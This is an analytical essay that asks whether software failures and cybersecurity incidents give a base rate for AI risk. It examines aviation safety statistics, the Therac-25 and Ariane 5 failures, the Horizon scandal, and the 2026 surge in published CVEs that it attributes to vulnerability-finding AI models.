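# Software Failures and Cybersecurity Incidents as a Base Rate for AI Safety

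## What would it mean for software's harms to decline?

Forecasters estimating how often a technology will cause harm usually start from a base rate, which is how often that harm occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of car insurance, where an insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers.

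Artificial intelligence (AI) has very little history of this kind. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and presents the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. That may be right, but people also used far more AI in 2025 than in 2023, which alone would push the count up.

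With so little data, forecasters use the records of other things. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, made one estimate from several reference classes, including the share of large animal species that died out shortly after humans arrived, and gave some of them less weight based on intuition. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects this practice, arguing that an AI catastrophe has no reference class, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. The essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* contains a partial reply, that even when the present differs from the past, comparing the two helps identify what is new. The objection seems strong for human extinction but much weaker for thefts, outages and injuries, since earlier technologies caused many of these.

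The two obvious choices of earlier technology seem to point in opposite directions. Many physical machines became safer per use as experience accumulated. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, while departures rose 22% over the same span.

Software is the usual counterexample to the idea that technologies become safer with use, because counts of published vulnerabilities and reported losses from cybercrime have risen for decades. If software is a real exception, and AI behaves like other software, forecasters should expect AI's harms to grow as AI spreads. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) similarly suggested that AI failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious. But if software only looks like an exception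 because its raw totals are being compared with aviation's rates, the comparison gives no reason for that pessimism.

### From a bug to a loss

A bug, or defect, is a fault in a program that can make it behave wrongly. Most bugs are a nuisance, and a few cause accidents. A vulnerability is a bug or design flaw that an attacker can use to break a system's security, and an exploit is a working method or program for doing so. A breach occurs when someone gains access to a system or its data without permission, whether through an exploit or by other means, such as a stolen password.

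Harm comes only at the end of this sequence, as lost money, lost service or injury, and the counts at each stage need not move together. Researchers who look harder will find more vulnerabilities even if the code has not become worse, and attackers may ignore most of them. Breaches may become rarer while the average breach becomes more expensive. Anyone who says software security is getting worse therefore needs to specify which of these quantities increased.

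Exposure is the amount of use, and dividing harm by exposure gives a rate. A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for much of the total. If 999 incidents cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the largest accounts for about half of all losses, and a random sample of 100 incidents would probably miss it.

### Total harm, harm per use and the worst event

A decline in software's harms could mean that total harm fell, that harm per unit of use fell, or that the worst single event became smaller. People often switch between these measures without noticing, but the measures can move in different directions, even within a single year in a well-measured industry. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that airline accidents fell from 95 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, and that the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per million departures. But deaths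 rose from 296 to 387, because one crash killed 260 people.

A change over a single year is weak evidence. ICAO counted a fall in fatal accidents from ten to four, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, used different criteria and counted a rise from seven to eight. IATA's figures are steadier over five-year periods, falling from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

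Severity is unstable even over a decade, because a single accident can substantially change the death toll. Boeing's tables for 2016–2025 list 31 fatal accidents and 1,115 deaths on board. Boeing excluded the 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board according to IATA, because its cause category was still undetermined. Including it would raise the number of fatal accidents by about 3% and the number of deaths on board by more than a fifth.

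Total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure, so it can rise or fall while the rate falls. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) warned that growing traffic alone would raise the number of jet accidents even if the rate kept falling slowly. Over the last two decades, however, the overall accident rate in Boeing's data fell 35% while departures rose 22%, so total accidents fell by roughly 20% (0.65 × 1.22 ≈ 0.79), which matches the drop Boeing reports. Had traffic doubled, the same improvement in the rate would have meant 30% more accidents.

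The right measure depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether to bank online cares about harm per use, while a government budgeting for police and hospitals needs to know the total harm. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns the worst event, and a decline in average harm is only limited reassurance about that.

### The safety learning curve

The idea that experience lowers harm has a standard mathematical form, which comes from the study of production costs. In 1936 Wright noticed that the cost of building an airplane fell as a power of the number already built. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) sets out the modern version, in which every doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by the same proportion. Put harm in the place of cost and the result is a safety learning curve:

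rate(N) = rate(1) × N^(−b)

Here N is cumulative use, rate(1) is the initial harm per unit of use, and b measures the speed of learning. Each doubling of N cuts the rate by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b). If b = 0, there is no learning, and if b is about 0.32, each doubling cuts the rate by 20%.

Suppose the rate of harm falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative use. A tenfold increase in cumulative use is about 3.3 doublings, and 0.8 raised to the power 3.3 is about 0.48, so the rate falls to about 48% of its starting level. If yearly use has also grown tenfold, yearly harm is 10 × 0.48, or about 4.8 times its starting level, even though each use is about twice as safe.

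Suppose harm per use falls as N^(−b), where N is cumulative use. When use grows by a steady percentage each year, yearly use rises in proportion to cumulative use, so yearly harm is proportional to N^(1−b). It declines only if b is greater than 1, meaning that harm per use more than halves with every doubling of cumulative use. Once growth stops, yearly use stays flat while cumulative use keeps rising, so any positive b reduces yearly harm. A rising total in a young, fast-growing technology is therefore poor evidence against quite rapid learning.

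Duffey and Saull think the learning curve describes accidents as well as it describes costs. Their "learning hypothesis", which *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk* (2009) applies to shipping, is that people make fewer mistakes as they gain experience with a technology, and that accident rates fall as a result. But RAND's *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* found that a hyperbolic model of improving reliability tracked fighter accidents more accurately than a learning curve did.

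The airliner record also fits poorly with a curve driven by use alone. Boeing counts 998 million jet departures since 1959, including 33.1 million in 2025, so cumulative departures cannot have come close to doubling between the middle of one decade and the middle of the next. Yet the fatal accident rate fell 60%, a far steeper decline than 20% per doubling. Regulation, accident investigation and newer aircraft presumably contributed, and they need not keep pace with the number of flights. It seems safest to treat the curve as a description of a trend and not as its cause.

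The cost literature offers one hint that software might improve slowly. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) derives the power law from a model in which designers keep trying new components, and finds that more complex designs improve more slowly. The result concerns costs, so extending it to harm is a guess, though not an unreasonable one for programs with millions of interlocking parts.

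### Choosing what to divide by

All of this assumes a unit of use. Aviation uses the departure, and Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* quotes Boeing's explanation that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours. The most common accidents IATA recorded in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage. Nearly all of these happen at the start or end of a flight, so a ten-hour flight has about as many chances for them as a one-hour flight.

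Software has no such natural unit. It runs continuously, one program can serve millions of people, and it is built into everything from payment networks to pacemakers. *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (Jardine, 2015) is the best-known attempt to supply a denominator. It compares a town of 1,000 people that has 100 violent crimes a year with a city of 100,000 that has 1,000. The city has ten times the crime but a tenth of the risk per person. In more than 30 comparisons covering 2008–2014, Jardine divided indicators of cybercrime by measures of the internet's size, including users, smartphones sold, websites, data traffic and contribution to GDP. The raw numbers always looked worse than the adjusted ones, and for some indicators the raw numbers worsened while the adjusted ones improved.

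Five denominators come up most often, and each suits some harms better than others. The number of users is the closest parallel to a city's population, but it treats a person who checks email once a week like one who runs a business from a phone. The number of devices accounts for people who own several, but it gives an internet-connected light bulb the same weight as a hospital server. Lines of code are a sensible base for counting bugs but a bad one for harm, because some code never runs, while a single line in a payment system may run a billion times a day. Transactions are the closest parallel to departures in aviation, and they work well for measuring payment fraud, but a power grid's operation can't be divided into transactions. Researchers who study breaches often use firm-years, one company operating for one year, because companies suffer and disclose breaches. A firm-year counts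 the same after a company moves its whole business online, so a rising rate may only mean that firms now use more software.

Whether harms have declined can depend on the choice of denominator. If incidents double while the number of users grows by half and the number of devices triples, incidents per user rise by a third but incidents per device fall by a third.

Part of Jardine's argument is also weaker for software because many users share the same flaws. A mugging has one victim, so if the number of muggings stays fixed while the population grows, each resident faces less risk. But a single flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who uses it. Dividing the number of new flaws by the number of users therefore makes security appear to improve as the number of users grows, even though each flaw exposes more people. The number of users is a reasonable denominator for harms that strike people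 one at a time, such as fraud, but a misleading one for shared flaws.

A good denominator also cannot make up for poor data in the numerator, as Jardine concedes in *Mind the denominator* (2018), a later defence of the approach. Software failures are much easier to keep quiet than a jet's collapsed landing gear. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* lists failures that nobody notices, indirect costs that are hard to trace and incidents that victims never report. The OECD's *New Perspectives on Measuring Cybersecurity* adds that the organisations holding the key data often have no incentive to share them.

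The sharpest disagreement is over whether a rate is the right measure. Geer (2015), a security researcher, agreed with Jardine that raw counts mislead but questioned whether changing the divisor was enough, because he worried about the heavy tail. He cited Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, who argued that nuclear bombs explode less often than ordinary shells but are not safer. In a heavy-tailed system, the typical day can keep improving while the rare bad day gets worse, and an average over past years will usually understate the danger because the largest event has yet to happen.

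Geer's example is the Nimda worm of September 2001, which spread by five methods at once and left a back door in the machines it infected. An older virus that made modems dial 911 was still in circulation. Geer argues that if someone had sent that virus through Nimda's back doors, emergency lines across the United States could have jammed overnight. Nobody did, and the statistics for that year don't reflect how close this came to happening.

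Geer asserts that cyber incidents follow a distribution this extreme but doesn't estimate its shape, so his column establishes a possibility and not a trend. It does distinguish an individual user's odds from the size of the largest possible failure, which Jardine doesn't separate when he concludes that cyberspace is safer than people think. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, which Geer and Jardine later wrote with Leverett, concluded that as the internet concentrates around a few large hubs, risk moves to those hubs and the risk to the whole system grows. Both positions can be true, because an individual user's odds may improve during the same years in which the largest possible failure grows.

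## Have accidents caused by faulty software become rarer?

Accidents with no attacker are the fairest test of whether software becomes safer with experience, as machines have, because airliners and radiotherapy machines both hurt people through mistakes in design or operation, and nobody is trying to defeat each repair. But software has no equivalent of Boeing's tables of airliner accidents. The evidence consists of a handful of accidents that investigators examined in detail, one serious attempt to count deaths, and the records of a few closely regulated industries.

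### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals had installed only eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct how the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger because a filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed much of the output. A rotating turntable placed either the magnets that spread the electrons or the X-ray target and filter in the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a concentrated overdose.

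AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from code for the older Therac-6 and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^(−11), without justifying the number.

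A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No estimate | Survived with minor disability | Unknown |
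| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died five months later | Fast editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Fast editing |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill | Counter overflow |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds or so that the program took to set the machine's bending magnets. The program should have checked for edits throughout that time, but after the first of several short delays it cleared the flag that triggered the check. One part of the program therefore kept the settings for a strong X-ray beam, while another part used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The code did not check whether the beam settings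 matched the turntable position.

The overdose overloaded the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. In the March accident the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she always did when the machine paused, and the beam fired again. Her video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

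Only a practised operator could type fast enough to trigger this fault, so the machine became more dangerous as its users gained experience. Safety learning curves are normally based on the assumption that experience reduces risk.

The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. While the machine was preparing for a treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Any value other than zero triggered a check of the turntable's position. But the counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the full beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for using a light to line up the patient.

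AECL reacted slowly because it did not believe the reports. When the physicist in Marietta asked whether an overdose was possible, its engineers told him it was not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". Canadian regulators asked AECL to add an independent check on the turntable and to make the machine shut down fully after certain errors. AECL did neither, and only cut the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury there and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Fritz Hager, a physicist in Tyler, finally reproduced the overdose with the operator's help.

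AECL then asked hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the switch. More thorough changes were not in place when the sixth patient was injured, and the company's quality manager said those changes would have prevented the accident. US and Canadian regulators halted routine use from February to August 1987, and AECL eventually added the hardware interlocks.

The editing fault that killed Therac-25 patients in Texas also existed in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, it blew fuses whenever a new class of students used the machine, sometimes three times a week, but independent circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. Counting bugs would therefore treat the two machines alike, and counting injuries would miss the Therac-20's fault.

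### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

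A routine in the unit converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Engineers had designed the software for Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster. The conversion failed because the number was too large, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters away, which set off the self-destruct system.

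The routine that failed had no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown halted at the last moment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

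The overflow was foreseeable. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

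AECL and the Ariane engineers made similar mistakes. Both reused code that had worked well on an earlier machine. That record was weak evidence that the code would work on the new machines, because AECL's lacked the old interlocks and Ariane's flew a less gentle trajectory. Both also planned for parts that break at random, but a spare doesn't protect against software faults if it runs the same program, because both copies will fail on the same input. The inquiry board criticised the Ariane programme's view that software should be considered correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming it is faulty until shown to be correct.

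Two cases can't establish a trend, and these two are famous partly because investigators had unusual access to documents and wreckage. Most failures never receive that attention. The two cases also come from different industries, with no common measure of use. The Therac-25 regained its interlocks after 1987, but that shows learning on only one machine. Leveson's review *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, found that software was still often replacing hardware backups in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and that many engineers still believed software doesn't fail.

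### Counting deaths and recalls

For *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gathered reports of fatal computer-related accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992. He counted about 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. He attributed more than 90% of them mainly to the way people and computers interacted, about 4% to physical causes such as electromagnetic interference, and about 3% to software errors.

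That 3% is about 30 people. Two were Therac-25 patients, and the other 28 were American soldiers who died in 1991 when a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic cannot represent exactly. After the computer had run continuously for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, enough for the radar to look for the missile in the wrong place. The Patriot failure accounts for more than nine-tenths of the deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software errors. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer such event in the following decade would have looked like a trend.

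MacKenzie also had no denominator, and nobody seems to have repeated his work in the same way. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) still cited his figures and still noted the lack of good data. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who has catalogued computer failures for decades, warned that the 2015 edition of his list, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, was missing many recent cases because the upkeep had become so laborious. A count of its entries might therefore show a decline that reflects only the limits of Neumann's time.

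Selective reporting also distorts the counts. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, notes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. People often don't report failures even when the law requires it. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration, the regulator of medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Only manufacturers and importers had to report until 1990, when Congress extended the duty to hospitals. If reporting rose from 1% of cases to 2%, the number of recorded accidents would double with no change in safety.

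Recalls are easier to count because manufacturers have to notify regulators. The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues later examined 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. They classed about 23% as computer-related and attributed roughly two-thirds of those, or about 15% of all the recalls, to software. That is nearly double the earlier share, though the two studies used different methods.

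The rise is weak evidence that software became more dangerous. Many devices that had no software in 1992 depended on it by 2011, so software's share of recalls would have grown even if the code had improved. In the FDA's figures, 79% of the software recalls involved faults that manufacturers introduced while changing the software after its first release. Software may therefore not become more reliable with experience the way a mechanical design can, because each correction can add a new fault.

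Vehicle recalls are even harder to interpret. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autosteer feature might not do enough to prevent misuse by drivers, and it fixed them with a remote software update. Regulators count this as one recall, just as they would for a defective airbag that a garage has to replace. The complaint was that the feature had too few safeguards, not that the software had a bug. Remote updates also make recalls cheaper, so manufacturers may become more willing to recall cars for minor faults.

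### Certified avionics and the 737 MAX

Civil aviation offers the strongest evidence that software can be very reliable. Regulators accept the DO-178 standards, first published in 1982, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Each program gets a level based on the worst consequence of its failure, from A for a catastrophe to E for no effect on safety. At level A, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own, and independent reviewers check much of the work.

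Before 2018, no investigation had traced a fatal airliner crash to a coding error in certified flight software. That record covers many millions of flights, so it is evidence of a reliability that no practical amount of testing before release could have demonstrated. There were close calls, however. In 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that one of its computers had sent false data in a pattern that the flight control software's filtering could not handle.

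It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to DO-178. Airliners also have duplicate systems and pilots who can take over, and these may hide software faults as the Therac-20's circuits did.

Software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. Boeing had added a software function called MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and on both flights that sensor's reading was wrong, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

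Many engineers have argued that these accidents weren't software failures, because the code met its specification and the specification was wrong. They have a strong case. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation, so it did not class such a failure as catastrophic. That classification made it acceptable to rely on a single sensor. DO-178 is a process for making sure that a program meets its requirements, and it was never meant to establish that the requirements are safe.

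But an estimate of how often software causes harm can't count only coding errors, because that would leave out most of the harm. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, and that the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual. Ariane 5 was also a requirements failure, since its unit shut down exactly as specified.

Aviation's record depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. Coding errors in certified flight software have caused almost no accidents, but if faulty requirements count too, one badly specified function caused nearly a third of the 1,115 deaths on Boeing's list for 2016–2025. The fatal accident rate for that decade was still 60% lower than in the previous one, even as software took on more of the work. This suggests that software did not add more risk than the rest of the system removed.

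### Harm without an accident

Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal caused large-scale harm that no accident database would have recorded. Faults in Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the inquiry's summary of the first part of its final report, calls the effect on them "disastrous". Some had to repay small sums they had never lost, and others went to prison.

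The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide. If all 13 deaths were due to Horizon, an accounting program caused more deaths than the Therac-25 did. Sources also differ on the number of convictions. The Independent gives around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions and convictions between 1999 and 2015, while Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports more than 700 convictions and around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions.

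Many more people were victims, and by 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was still some months away from publishing the rest of his report, so there is not yet a full official account of what went wrong.

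As happened with the Therac-25, the Post Office trusted its software over the people who said it was wrong. The first volume of the inquiry's report found that managers insisted Horizon was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, which a branch manager with no access to Horizon's code could rarely do.

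The damage built up over 16 years in thousands of separate disputes, each of which looked at the time like theft or poor bookkeeping. Similar errors in systems that decide on benefits, credit or taxes could also go unrecorded, whereas large outages, such as the one CrowdStrike caused in 2024, are noticed the same day.

### What the counts can support

Sudden deaths from software errors, such as those in crashes and overdoses, have probably become rarer per use. MacKenzie found about 30 deaths from software errors up to 1992. Computers have since spread into cars, hospitals, factories and phones, so there would have to be many times more deaths for the rate to have stayed the same. Thousands of sudden deaths from software errors would be hard to overlook entirely, though investigators could easily attribute some to other causes, as AECL did when it blamed a faulty switch for the Hamilton overdose.

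Aviation's figures are much better, but they can't show whether software's own contribution has changed. The two 737 MAX crashes came from the same flawed design, so they are closer to one event than to two. A constant low rate could easily produce one event in a decade after decades with none.

There isn't even a starting figure for gradual harms. In October 2026 the British government announced an independent investigation into the software postmasters used before Horizon, more than 25 years after Horizon replaced it.

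## Why do published vulnerability counts keep rising?

Nobody keeps a central register of accidents caused by software, but a public register of vulnerabilities has existed since 1999. It gained about 100,900 entries from 1 January to 21 November 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025.

### How a flaw gets a number

The register is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, whose entries are called CVEs. MITRE, an American non-profit, launched it with federal sponsorship, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA unveils roadmap to modernize CVE program*.

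A CVE entry usually starts when someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the product. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers, then decides whether the flaw deserves its own entry and reserves a number. Once a fix is ready, or the finder's deadline has passed, the CNA publishes a short record of the flaw and the products it affects. CVE-2026-1731, for example, is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let attackers run commands without logging in. An AI agent from the firm Hacktron found it.

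CISA (2025) reported more than 460 CNAs. Many are software companies that number flaws in their own products, and others are security firms or open-source projects. Each CNA largely decides for itself how serious a bug must be to get an entry, and whether to number old bugs that never had one. These decisions can change the yearly total by thousands without any change in the software.

The catalogue also has gaps because large cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, as Google's researchers noted in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). As more software moves to the cloud, more flaws may go uncounted.

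Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add details such as a severity score to every published vulnerability entry. In April 2026, having fallen too far behind, they decided to do this only for the riskiest flaws (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026).

### The series since 1999

The catalogue received roughly 1,000 entries in 1999 and about 6,600 in 2006. In 2016 it received slightly fewer, around 6,400, even though the smartphone and much of the modern web had arrived in between. In 2017 the yearly total more than doubled, to over 14,000.

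Published vulnerability counts roughly doubled in 2017, which is too fast for more dangerous software to explain. Before then, researchers had complained that MITRE took too long to answer requests for identifiers, or refused them. MITRE then recruited more CNAs, the organizations that assign identifiers, and simplified its request process. Much of the 2017 jump was probably a backlog clearing, which would also mean that counts had stayed flat for the previous decade partly because MITRE could process only so many flaws.

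The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* covers the years since 2020. Its rows add up to these totals:

| Year | CVEs published | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 | +111% |

Epoch AI's figure for 2020 is probably too low. It lists only 621 CVEs for January 2020, less than half the number for January 2021, perhaps because its data leave out flaws that received their identifiers in 2019 or earlier. Counts based on NIST's database give about 18,300 for 2020, which would mean the annual count grew about 2.6-fold from 2020 to 2025 instead of 3.3-fold.

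Other counts for 2025 are slightly higher. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the researcher Jerry Gamblin counted 48,185, and Computer Weekly (2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) counted 49,972. Gamblin combined the CVE catalogue with NIST's database, while Epoch AI used the catalogue alone. Counts can also differ because CNAs later withdraw some entries, and because people assign entries near New Year to different years. The highest 2025 total is less than 5% above the lowest, so the choice of count hardly affects the trend.

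### New issuers and old bugs

The number of vulnerabilities published per year grew by about 11,400 between 2023 and 2024. A large share of that increase came from a single project, the Linux kernel, changing how it kept records. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system that runs most servers, became a CNA in February 2024, so its developers could assign CVEs themselves. According to Epoch AI, they then assigned CVEs to thousands of bug fixes that they had copied into older versions of the kernel. They treat almost any kernel bug as a possible security problem, so they number fixes that other projects would release without comment.

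Counts also rose because three security firms, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, began assigning large numbers of CVEs to flaws in plugins for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Small developers write most of these plugins. In the first four months of 2025, Patchstack alone issued 3,219 CVEs, a fifth of the world total.

*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares the number of CVEs that each organisation issued from January to April 2026 with the number it issued in the same months of 2025.

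| Issuer | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had published many security warnings under its own numbering system. In late 2025 it began giving those old warnings CVE identifiers too. VulnCheck, a security company, began numbering flaws that no other CNA had claimed.

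In Epoch AI's table, the world total for those four months rose by 4,324, from 15,941 to 20,265. GitHub's and VulnCheck's counts rose by a combined 4,339, while the gains and losses of all other organisations roughly cancelled out. Many of the flaws GitHub numbered were already public, so its part of the growth largely reflects record-keeping.

The effect of having more CNAs is harder to isolate. Some new CNAs assign IDs to flaws that nobody would have recorded before, but others only took over work from MITRE, whose own count fell 29% partly for that reason.

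Growth in the number of products is even harder to measure, but AI software gives a rough idea. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software between January and August 2026. Few of these products existed five years ago, but they account for less than 3% of all CVEs in those months.

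### AI-assisted discovery since spring 2026

Bookkeeping alone doesn't explain the rise after April. Monthly CVEs tripled from 5,650 in April to 17,004 in October, and the total from May to October was about 45,200 higher than in the same months of 2025. If GitHub and VulnCheck had kept adding CVEs at their earlier pace, they would account for about 6,500 of these, or one in seven.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could find vulnerabilities by itself, and gave selected partners access so they could fix their own software. By 22 May, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic was claiming that the model had helped find more than 10,000 serious bugs. OpenAI launched a similar programme in May.

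The surge also appears at companies that had numbered their own flaws for years. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, a monthly record at the time, and more than a thousand in November. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) compares the fixes that three companies released in all of 2025 with those they released from January to October 2026. Fixes rose from 270 to 3,686 for Google's Chrome browser, from 1,209 to 4,265 at Microsoft, and from 1,379 to 3,561 at Oracle, which makes database and business software. These companies were already CNAs, so new issuers can't account for their increases, though some of the companies may also have started to number flaws that they used to fix without disclosing.

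The three companies released about 8,700 more fixes than in 2025, equal to roughly a sixth of the growth in CVEs over those ten months. The comparison is rough because companies sometimes release several fixes for one CVE.

Counting only flaws whose finders credited AI gives a much smaller number. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) matched two lists of these flaws and counted 1,061 in the first half of the year, about 3% of all CVEs. He also found that only 126 of the 23,019 findings announced by Anthropic had become published CVEs, and called the impact of AI discovery "real but modest". By November his colleague Josh Bressers had told reporters that AI was undeniably behind most of the increase. Both may have been right when they spoke, because two-thirds of the year's CVEs so far came out after June.

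Counts of AI-found vulnerabilities based on credit will also be too low, because CVE records have no standard field for AI involvement and many engineers who find a bug with an AI tool presumably don't mention it. AI assistance probably caused most of the growth since May, although this conclusion is based on timing and the weakness of the other explanations.

AI tools also produce many false or trivial reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. Such reports don't become CVEs unless a CNA accepts them, so the catalogue understates the work this surge creates.

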